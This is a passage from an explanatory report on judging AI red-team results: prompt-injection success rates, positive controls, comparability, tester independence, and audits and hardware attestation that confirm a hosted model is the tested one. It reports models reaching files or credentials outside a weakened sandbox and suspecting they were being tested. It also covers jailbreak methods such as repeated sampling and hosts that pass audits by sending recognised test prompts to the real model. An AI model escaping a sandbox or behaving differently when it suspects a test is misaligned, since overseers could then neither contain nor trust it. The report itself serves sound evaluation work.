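A success that the tester can reproduce also proves that the model is capable of the bad behaviour, whereas no number of failed attempts can prove that it isn't. An attacker needs only one email that works, so if the tester had found one, the bank would want to see it before looking at the rate.

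Reported failures need checking too. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples. According to SecurityWeek, it concluded that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, so testers have good reason to keep the exact prompts and answers so that others can repeat the attack.

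### Telling a weak model from a strong one

A failed attack is good news only if the attack would probably have worked on a weaker model. Kaur therefore generalises the formula. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a test procedure succeeds against a model with the higher risk, and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. After *n* clean runs, the likelihood ratio is:

```
likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n
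```

If a team of attackers breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones, one failed campaign against the bank's model divides the odds that the model is weak by nine. A fixed prompt set in which each prompt breaks 0.1% of weak models and 0.05% of strong ones would need about 4,400 failed prompts to match this. A team that breaks 90% of both weak and strong models has a high attack success rate, but its failure against the bank's model would be a matter of luck and would leave the odds unchanged. If a team's rates were 90% and 85%, five failures would divide the odds by about 7.6, which is still less than the first team achieves with one. These rates are illustrations, and Kaur doesn't attribute them to any real team.

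An attack success rate measured on one model can't distinguish these teams. To estimate *q*₁, the tester needs a positive control, which is a reference model it knows is vulnerable. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test succeeds against them. The bank could ask its tester to send the same 520 emails to an older model known to obey hidden instructions. If that model also scored 0, the emails would be too weak or the harness broken, and the bank's clean result would be worthless. This check would catch the assistant that passes because it never opens an email.

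Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Without one, Kaur falls back on the highest plausible value, which may make the clean result look weaker than it is.

A positive control can also mislead if the newer model recognises tests and the reference model doesn't. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) describes Anthropic's tests in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment that the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Some of the improvement may therefore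 come from recognising the test. Anthropic says that this suspicion makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Fixed prompts, human attackers and automated attackers

The bank's tester used a fixed set of prompts, which is cheap and lets anyone who has the set repeat the test exactly. A fixed set works well for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned, as OpenAI describes doing in its Astra model with regression tests on known jailbreaks. But a provider can train a model to refuse the prompts in a public set without making it much safer against others. A clean result then means that these attacks, and perhaps similar ones, no longer work.

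Human attackers read the model's answers and change their approach. A skilled team's failure to break the model is much stronger evidence of security than 520 failed prompts, but it is harder to express as a number. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Counting it as a hundred would greatly exaggerate the evidence. For a second trial, a different person must start again without the first person's notes. The bank should therefore ask how many separate campaigns the tester ran, how long they lasted and how often the same people break comparable models.

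Automated attackers are programs, often language models, that rewrite an attack after each refusal. They can run many campaigns overnight, which solves the problem of small sample sizes. However, a hundred runs of the same program will all miss any attack method that the program never generates. If a weak program finds no successful attacks, that is also little evidence of what a stronger one could do.

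The choice of attack method can change the result greatly. Plushcap summarises a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with software from the security company Promptfoo. The baseline prompts succeeded 4.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for an automated method that used a single message and 78.5% for one that used several. The whole evaluation took about half an hour. A developer who saw only the baseline figure would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

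### Why rates from different testers are seldom comparable

If a second tester reports a rate of 4% for a rival model, the bank can't conclude that its own model is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately.

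The first condition fails when testers count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on the same model. For the older method, the researchers generated one answer per harmful request. For their own, they generated 392 answers per request under 49 settings and used a scoring program to select the most promising one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%, so the new method may be no better than the older one.

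Chouldechova and colleagues showed how much repetition alone can do by sending harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without any jailbreak and sampling 50 answers to each at a very high temperature. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on this model, though with a slightly different scoring system.

The bank's report gives one attempt per prompt, so its 0% isn't comparable with any rate that allows several.

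Accurate measurement depends partly on the prompts. One collection of supposedly harmful requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the collection's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

The scoring program, or judge, also makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is:

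```
measured rate = (share of true successes the judge detects) × α
              + (share of failures the judge counts as successes) × (1 − α)
```

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models (α = 50%) and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model. In the bank's test, the danger is that the judge misses successful attacks. If it detected only 80% of them, the upper bound of 0.57% would become about 0.72%. But the bank's scoring rule is simple, since software can check whether the assistant sent the reply the attacker asked for.

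Test conditions can matter more than the model, even within one company's report. VentureBeat compares results from the February 2026 system card (the report a provider publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

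Governments have not settled on one method either. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have objected to the lack of standardisation between the British and American institutes. The UK AI Security Institute hopes the first joint guidance from an international network of such institutes will make evaluations more comparable. Until testers follow a common method, the safest comparisons are between models that one tester attacked in the same way, with the same number of attempts and the same judge.

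### Reading a result from a 2026 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a prompt injection test run by Gray Swan, which developed the benchmark with the British and American government institutes and several model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios based on public competitions in which people tried to make AI agents leak data, destroy data or make unintended payments. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from the competition entries. Anthropic reports that the new model is its most robust on this benchmark.

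The 1,804 attacks are probably weaker evidence than the same number of independent attacks, because each scenario has about 49 on average and these are likely to succeed or fail together. If all 1,804 were independent and all had failed, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.17%. With a within-scenario correlation (*ρ*) of just 0.1, they would be worth about 312 independent attacks, and the upper bound would be about 1% even if all had failed.

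Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several target models. This is a strength, because attacks already known to break models provide something close to a positive control. The selection also introduces a bias. Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions usually do worse, since the attackers often tailored their attacks to them. A newer model that wasn't a target has an advantage, which may explain some of its lead over its predecessors. People devised the attacks by adapting to a model's answers, but the benchmark replays them as a fixed set.

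The tested configuration limits what a reader can conclude about a model. Gray Swan tested Claude models with Anthropic's standard blocking filters but without its special defences against prompt injection. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead, so the result reflects both models and the filter. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards. Rankings of Claude against other companies' models are therefore less reliable than rankings among Claude models.

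This would be useful evidence for a bank considering Fable 5.1. It comes from an outside tester, concerns the right kind of attack and includes unwanted payments among the harms. It supports the claim that the model resists known, widely effective injections better than earlier Claude models did. But it does not provide a rate that the bank could multiply by the number of hostile emails it expects.

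### Access, payment and the right to publish

Testers have employers, customers and contracts, which can limit their independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outsiders have no reliable way to check leading developers' safety and security claims, and that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts. Readers can judge a tester's independence, though not quantify it, by finding out what the tester was able to see, who paid for the test, and who decided what to publish.

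What a test can show depends on the tester's access to the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) finds that outside testers mostly examine models with the safeguards already applied. A clean result from such a test doesn't show how the model would behave if an attacker got past the filters. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a research group, told NPR that outside testers also often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. A short test is less likely to break a weak model, which lowers *q*₁ and makes a clean result less informative.

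Testers can benefit from a company without charging it a fee. The non-profit METR, one of the best-known testers, takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. METR labels each of its model reports as a partnership or as done without company involvement, a simple practice that other testers could copy. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is more awkward. The consulting firm is to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, but it also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

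One remedy is to pay testers from another source. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the US government's standards for testing advanced models. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Liu also objects to a US order that lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, because no outsider could catch errors. The same objection applies to a provider that writes and grades its own test.

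The right to publish is easy to overlook because readers can't tell that a report was withheld. A model with a true rate of 0.5% has a 7% chance of a clean result on 520 prompts. If a provider commissioned ten such tests with different prompts and could choose which to release, the chance of getting at least one clean report would be about 54%. Publishing only that report would be misleading even if every tester were honest and competent. The bank should ask whether the provider could have blocked publication and whether there were other tests.

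Reporting practices vary a great deal. Some testers publish full reports on their own websites. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that Google DeepMind pays outside testers to attack its models. The testers hand over their data and analyses, and the company's own experts rate the severity of the outputs and write the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned external tests but did not name the testers, so readers can't question them.

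Contact between testers and a company's staff can also cause conflict. In October 2026, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with them. If employees are afraid to talk to outside testers, the testers will learn less.

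### Provider-run or independent tests?

Providers have good reasons to run tests themselves. Their staff can attack versions with and without safeguards, repeat a test at every stage of training and fix a weakness the same day. They don't need to wait for a contract or share a slow connection. They also know the harness, which OpenAI notes can affect how well a model uses tools or recovers from mistakes. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations in the Fable 5.1 system card in-house.

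A provider profits from a good test result. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreaks that OpenAI chose, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement on the set, but customers can't tell how hard the set is. An outside tester has less reason to choose easy attacks and may think of ones that the provider's staff would not. The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that outside assessments can add independence and expertise.

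A bank can reasonably give more weight to a weakness that a provider admits than to a clean result that it announces, because the provider has little to gain from inventing a weakness. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. For a clean result, the bank should prefer an independent tester with deep access, if it can find one. If it has to choose between a provider with full access and an outsider with two days and a public account, the provider's test may well be more informative, provided that the provider publishes its method and its failures.

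### Whether companies act on outside findings

An outside test can also make a model safer if the company fixes what the tester finds. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the UK AI Security Institute. Some led to product changes, others to better policy enforcement or further training of its filters. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and strengthen its monitoring. These changes are specific, but OpenAI chose which examples to report.

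For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings that might pose a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, the company gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

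Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company publicly documented a particular fix and linked it to the finding. Companies have good reasons to repair some security flaws quietly, and those repairs would count as no response, so the 86% is not the share of weaknesses that companies ignored. But customers can't see quiet repairs either. If the bank's tester had found 12 successful attacks and the provider had announced no fix, the bank would have to assume that all 12 still worked until someone retested them.

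## Checking that the hosted service runs the tested version

The hypothetical bank's test record describes the snapshot P-large-2026-06-10 on cloud host C. The bank's assistant requests a model by that name, and the host decides which weights and software handle the request. The bank can compare names, read the rules on upgrades and test the answers, but it can't inspect the model itself.

### What a model name fixes

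Most snapshot names used to include a date, but some newer ones do not. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration the company does not update. IDs from before the Claude 4.6 generation include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. For these models, the API also accepts aliases such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which move to the newest dated snapshot. Later IDs have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but is a snapshot. A developer with a test record for "claude-sonnet-4-5" would have to find out which snapshot the tester used, while a record for "claude-sonnet-4-6" already identifies it.

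The same snapshot also has different IDs on different hosts. Amazon Bedrock adds "anthropic." before the name. For models that Amazon serves across several regions, it adds another prefix, such as "global." or "us.", before that. An ID that begins with "global." doesn't tie the request to one region, so a developer who uses it can't match the request to a record that names a single region.

OpenAI's model names are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says snapshots lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent, yet the only name it lists is the undated gpt-6-astra. Other names are clearly reassigned to newer models. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records four updates to the model behind chat-latest between late June and late November 2026, six to nine weeks apart. A security result for chat-latest would therefore soon describe a model no longer served under that name. OpenAI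 recommends other models for production use.

In 2025, Google's *Gemini models* listed the undated gemini-2.5-flash as the stable version and the dated gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20 as a preview. Google Cloud also offered aliases that updated automatically to point to the latest stable model. Because a date doesn't always indicate a stable version, developers have to look up the naming rule for each provider and model generation.

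### Upgrades and retirements

Hosts eventually retire every snapshot, and they differ in how they handle later requests for it. Microsoft, which hosts models from OpenAI and other companies on Azure, lets customers choose among three upgrade policies. Customers set the policy separately for each deployment (one customer's installation of a model), and can do so only for standard deployments.

| Policy | When a new default version appears | When the current version retires | Effect on an inherited result |
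|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out of automatic upgrades | No change | Requests fail with errors | Covers the version in use until it retires |
| Upgrade to each new default | Deployment switches | Deployment switches | Lapses at the first switch |
| Upgrade when the current version expires | No change | Deployment switches to the next available version | Covers the version in use until it retires, then lapses without an error |

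Opting out of automatic upgrades is the best way to keep an inherited test result applicable, because the assistant stops working when its model version is retired instead of continuing on an untested one. If the bank's staff miss the retirement date, there will be an outage. Upgrading at expiry avoids the outage, but the staff may not notice that the tester's report now covers a retired version.

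Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before a new version becomes the default, which leaves little time to find a new test report. The bank's fictional tester needed a week to get from its first attack to a finished record, even though it already had a contract and a test harness.

The bank can't tell from the policy alone which version is running, because two deployments with the same policy can run different versions. Microsoft upgrades ordinary Azure deployments on schedule even if the new version has not yet reached their region. In Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies, Microsoft leaves a deployment unchanged if the new version isn't available in the same region and deployment type. Customers can look up the current version in the deployment's details or have their software query it.

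After a model's shutdown date, OpenAI's standard API stops accepting requests for it. Google Cloud typically returns a 404 (not found) error for a retired model. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI sometimes gives less notice than its policy states. On 14 October 2026, it announced that the dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. Developers can have their software read the shutdown date that OpenAI attaches to a model's entry in the API instead of relying on the policy.

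A reseller can also change which model a customer reaches. APIYI's *Nano Banana Pro / 2 redirected to the GA versions from Jun 20* (2026) concerns two preview image models that Google planned to shut down around 25 June. From 20 June, the reseller sent requests for the previews to the general releases, so customers could keep the old model names and didn't have to change any code. APIYI said the quality was identical, which may well be true. But if a bank bought its model through such a reseller, the name in its settings could match the tester's record while its requests went to a different release, and the bank would know only if it read the notice.

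### What can differ behind an unchanged name

Anthropic's guarantee covers the weights and configuration, but the company reserves the right to change the serving infrastructure, which includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic that picks each word. The classifiers matter most for a security result because they block attacks. If a stable model ID starts to behave differently, Anthropic says the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

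In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models received images but kept the models' names the same. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. That advice also applies to security tests, because a model that reads screenshots better may also read an attacker's hidden instructions better.

Safeguards can also depend on which API the developer uses. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors agents' work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation, but only in supported requests to its Responses API. An application that uses another API might therefore be less resistant to attacks than tests through the Responses API suggest.

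The differences are greater for openly available models, which any company can host. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 hosted versions of two such models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Many hosts save memory through quantisation, storing the weights as less precise numbers. Eight of the 37 versions were advertised as having 4-bit weights instead of the usual 16-bit, and ten were listed with no stated precision. Six ignored the temperature the customer requested. Two had a system prompt added by the host, which customers would know about only from the documentation.

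Serving software and hardware cause further differences. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 queries to several hosts and to local copies of the same models, with each model set to always choose the most probable word. The answers should have been identical, but none matched exactly. They attribute this to small variations in how graphics chips calculate and differences between the hosts' algorithms.

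### Degraded answers from Claude in 2025

The best-documented case of a hosted service changing while its name stayed the same is Anthropic's. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic attributes the problems to these faults alone and says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

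The longest-lasting fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

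Another fault began on 25 August because of a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It caused Claude to occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or make obvious errors in code. The fault affected three models on Anthropic's own API, lasting until 2 September for the last of them. It did not affect other hosts.

The remaining fault was in the low-level calculations that select tokens on the TPU servers. Claude generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token and sampling from the most likely ones. Some of these operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic had worked around part of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it removed the workaround because it believed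 it had fixed the cause, but the removal exposed a separate fault in a fast, approximate sorting step. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it on two other models, again only on its own API.

A tester who sent 520 prompts to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's API in the worst hour would have had about 83 of them misrouted on average. On Bedrock, about one would have been misrouted at the peak. The actual numbers could have varied widely, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. A result from one host in those weeks therefore might not have held for another, although both served the same model. Anthropic describes the effect on the quality of answers but gives no figures for resistance to attack, so we can't tell from this case how much security suffered, if at all.

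Anthropic announced on its status page on 12 September that it had identified the causes, 38 days after the first fault began (*Model output quality*, 2025). Users had begun to complain in early August, but their reports were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints. The company's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on the systems that serve customers. If a provider with full access needed weeks to find the causes, a bank that sees only the model's answers can't expect to notice every fault quickly.

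### Detecting a different model from its answers

The bank can still look for larger changes. A single strange answer proves little, because a model gives varying answers to the same prompt. An auditor therefore treats the host as a source of random text and asks whether its answers follow the same probability distribution as those of a reference known to be the right model:

```
P_host(answer | prompt) = P_reference(answer | prompt)   for every prompt
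```

A test of this hypothesis has a false alarm rate, which is the chance that it flags an honest host, and a power, which is the chance that it flags a host that uses another model. Both figures matter because a test that never flags anything has a false alarm rate of zero but also has no power.

To save money, a host might answer some requests with a cheaper model. Even a small share matters for security. Suppose 10% of the bank's requests went to a substitute that fell for 5% of hostile emails, while the tested model resisted them all. Overall, 0.5% of hostile emails would succeed, which is too many for an assistant that anyone can email.

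Simple checks don't detect such substitutions well. Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves and found that they could name at most their family and developer. Fewer than 5% of questions about size or precision produced a reliable answer, and a hidden prompt telling a model that it was Llama greatly reduced the accuracy of the check. Programs trained to recognise a model's style had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but did no better than guessing when the substitute was a quantised copy. Ability tests were little better, as the original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on the knowledge test MMLU and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. A dishonest host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

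### Tests that use a local copy

If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run an authentic copy and measure how well the host's answers fit it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose this procedure:

1. Choose 100 prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Send each to the host once and generate 100 answers to each with the local copy.
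2. Score every answer. At each position, the local model ranks all possible next tokens by probability. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer actually contains, so unexpected wording gives a high score.
3. For each prompt, find the host's rank *r*, which is the share of local answers that score lower than the host's answer. If it beats 63 of the 100, *r* is 0.63. Break ties at random.
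4. Check whether the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if both models are the same.

For the last step, Zhu and colleagues use the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which measures how far the ranks, sorted from smallest to largest, lie from perfectly even spacing:

```
ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i) ]²
```

Here *n* is the number of prompts and *r*(*i*) is the *i*-th smallest rank. The auditor flags the host if identical models would produce a value at least this large less than 5% of the time.

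Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power across all shares of substitution from 0 to 100%, with 1 as a perfect score. The test detected hidden system prompts designed to jailbreak the model well, with averages between 0.86 and 0.90. This is useful for a security audit because such a prompt could invalidate all of a tester's findings. Quantisation was harder to detect. The averages were 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies, and the test was practically useless for 8-bit copies of two of the three models. The test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two commercial hosts in at least 96% of trials, compared with 9% for the same model on a different chip in the laboratory. The hosts' settings could explain the difference, so it doesn't prove that they used another model.

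Honest differences in settings are the main difficulty. Mei and colleagues, who work at the company TokenRhythm Technologies, designed API-TAIL around the observation that a changed temperature or added system prompt shifts all of a host's answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. The method has three steps:

1. **Score.** The auditor sends 200 different prompts and runs the local copy over each answer. For every token, the copy gives the surprise *s* (the negative logarithm of its probability), the average surprise *H* to expect at that point, and the variance σ². The answer's score compares the total surprise with the expected total, in standard deviations.
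2. **Align.** The auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up as nearly as possible to zero. This removes shifts that all the answers share.
3. **Count.** The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the host if there are more than a fixed threshold.

The score in the first step is:

```
z = Σ (s − H) / √( Σ σ² )
```

To set the threshold, the auditor generates answers with the local copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, such as different temperatures, a default system prompt or penalties for repeated words. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that batches from the local copy exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts. The resulting thresholds were 5 to 8 answers out of 200. If the scores followed a normal curve exactly, an honest host would average about 0.3, so most of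 the threshold allows for unusual but legitimate settings.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 hosted endpoints that they classed as honest. With 200 requests per audit, it flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. When a substitute answered 10% of the requests, the method's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer length. When they calibrated the rank-based test on the same legitimate configurations, it had no power against 10% substitution in the two main settings they compared, both with short answers, because the allowance for honest differences had become larger than the signal.

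In all three weak settings, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. The power was 0.33 and 0.42 in the two settings with short answers. It was zero for long answers from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of requests didn't help. This is a serious gap for anyone relying on a test of a particular version, because an older release is an obvious substitute and may have weaknesses that the provider has since fixed.

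The method flagged a Qwen endpoint with an added system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. It flagged the 4-bit endpoints in at most 1.3% of audits with short answers. A bank that cared about quantisation would therefore learn little from an endpoint passing a short-answer audit.

These results are less certain because Mei and colleagues had to infer which hosts were honest from the hosts' descriptions and a brief check of the temperature setting. If an endpoint secretly used a substitute and passed, it would have counted as a success for the method. They also had to simulate partial substitution by mixing a substitute's real answers with locally generated ones, since no host would admit to the practice. The threshold also depends on the auditor's list of legitimate settings. When that list omitted repetition penalties, the false alarm rate for the developer's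 own Qwen endpoint rose to 27% on short answers.

### Comparing a host with the official API

Neither method works for a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, because both need the weights to score the answers. The host's own log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each token, are no substitute. Cai and colleagues found them to be the strongest signal available from software alone, but an auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and few hosts provide full log probabilities. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return any, and it doesn't let customers set the temperature.

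An auditor can instead compare two services that claim to run the same model, such as a reseller and the provider's official API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., 2026) does this with five prompts that each ask for a choice from a short list of items such as numbers, letters or colours. Models have distinct preferences even when told to choose at random. The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official API and keeps their frequencies as a fingerprint of the model. Each later audit needs only 50 answers per prompt from the reseller, 250 in all, to compare with the fingerprint.

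Suppose the official API answers "7" to one prompt in 400 of 1,000 cases, and the reseller in 10 of 50. A chi-squared test, the standard way to compare such counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.005. This means that two identical services would differ at least this much about once in 200 audits. Miao and colleagues combine the *p*-values of the five prompts with this formula:

```
T = (1/5) × Σ tan[ π × (1/2 − p) ]
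combined p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π
```

A *p*-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, and a very small one adds a lot. If the other four prompts each had a *p*-value of 0.5, the combined value would be about 0.023, and the auditor would flag the reseller at the usual 5% level. One prompt on which the models differ sharply can therefore be enough to flag the reseller, even if the models behave alike on the others.

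Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in 240 combinations of a claimed model and another that fully replaced it. For the four models whose costs they analysed, the method was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests. One audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the fingerprint cost no more than $0.96. In simulations, ten answers per prompt were enough to identify the substitute among the 15 other models 99.9% of the time.

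The method is less reliable when the reseller changes the settings. With a neutral system prompt or a shorter limit on answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits, so up to 31% could wrongly reject it. Under larger changes, GPT-6 Sol never passed. The bank should therefore send the prompts without its assistant's instructions, or with identical instructions to both services. A rejection then means that something differs, which could be the model, the settings or an added tool.

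Partial substitution is also harder to measure. Miao and colleagues estimated the substitute's share only in simulations, where the typical error with 250 requests was up to six percentage points. A reseller could learn to recognise five fixed prompts and send them to the real model. The tests with local copies use ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried theirs against a host that knows the method.

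A comparison with the official API can also miss a change. If the provider changes the model everywhere, both services change together and still match. The bank's tester could solve this by sending the five prompts to cloud host C during the security test and attaching the answers to the signed record. For less than a dollar, the bank could then compare today's service with the one the tester attacked.

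### Checks for the bank

The bank can automate most of its checks. It should send any test prompts from the same account and region that the assistant uses, because a host may route traffic from other accounts or regions differently.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare snapshot, host and region with the test record, and log the model name returned with each answer | The bank asks for the tested model | What the host has put behind the name |
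| Opt out of automatic upgrades, query the deployed version daily and record its retirement date | The host reports no change of version | Changes to filters, routing and serving software |
| Follow the provider's and host's changelogs and status pages | Neither has announced a relevant fault or fix | Faults that nobody has announced or found |
| Compare answers with the official API each month | Both services behave alike on these prompts | Small shares of substitution, and changes to both services |
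| Compare answers with those the tester saved | The service behaves on these prompts as it did during the test | Changes that affect only other prompts, including attacks |

The bank should expect some false alarms. At the worst rate that Mei and colleagues measured, weekly audits of an honest host would produce three or four a year. A sensible response to a first alarm is to repeat the audit and ask the host what has changed. If the host confirms a new version, the bank has to decide whether to renew the security test or stop relying on it. If the host denies any change, the bank can't tell who is right from the model's text output alone. A secure chip that signs a statement about the software it is running could provide stronger evidence, if the host offers one.

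All of these methods measure how closely two services resemble each other, so a faithful copy of a vulnerable model would pass every one of them. If the tester had found 12 successful attacks instead of none, a perfect match would mean that the same 12 emails would probably work on the bank's assistant. A mismatch does not prove that the service has become less secure, since the host may have added a filter that blocks more attacks, but the bank no longer knows whether the figure of 0 in 520 applies to the service it uses.

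## Tying test results to a running model with secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

The hypothetical bank can only measure from outside how closely the service's answers resemble those of the tested model. The host could provide better evidence with a statement signed by a secure chip, or with a mathematical proof attached to each answer. The bank could use either to confirm, without seeing the weights, that the model served as P-large-2026-06-10 has the same weights as the one the tester attacked.

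### Secure hardware and hardware attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's management software. The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory, so an administrator who copies it can't read the contents. The first enclaves held a single program, but newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, hold a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the GPU.

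The bank also needs to know what is running inside the enclave. Hardware attestation, a statement signed by the secure chip, tells it in four steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a digest of the software it loads.
2. The bank sends a fresh random number.
3. The chip signs the digest and the number with a protected key. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) traces the H100's signatures back to keys that NVIDIA fuses into the GPU during manufacture.
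4. The bank verifies the signature through the chip maker, checks that its own number is there, which rules out an old statement, and compares the digest with those of software it trusts.

The list of trusted digests needs maintenance, because software with a known flaw can still pass if the list is out of date. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says the evidence depends on the list's freshness, as well as on the enclave's design and the chip maker's signing system.

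A model's weights are usually too large to be part of the software that the chip measures at startup, so the enclave loads them later and the measured software has to check them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an experimental service whose measured software contains the expected digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and loads the model only if the files match. This would solve the bank's problem of the missing digest, because the enclave can compute the digest of files that the bank never sees.

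### Three steps from a test to an answer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link a test result to the answers customers later receive. It assumes that the provider won't reveal the weights, the tester won't reveal the test, and neither trusts the host.

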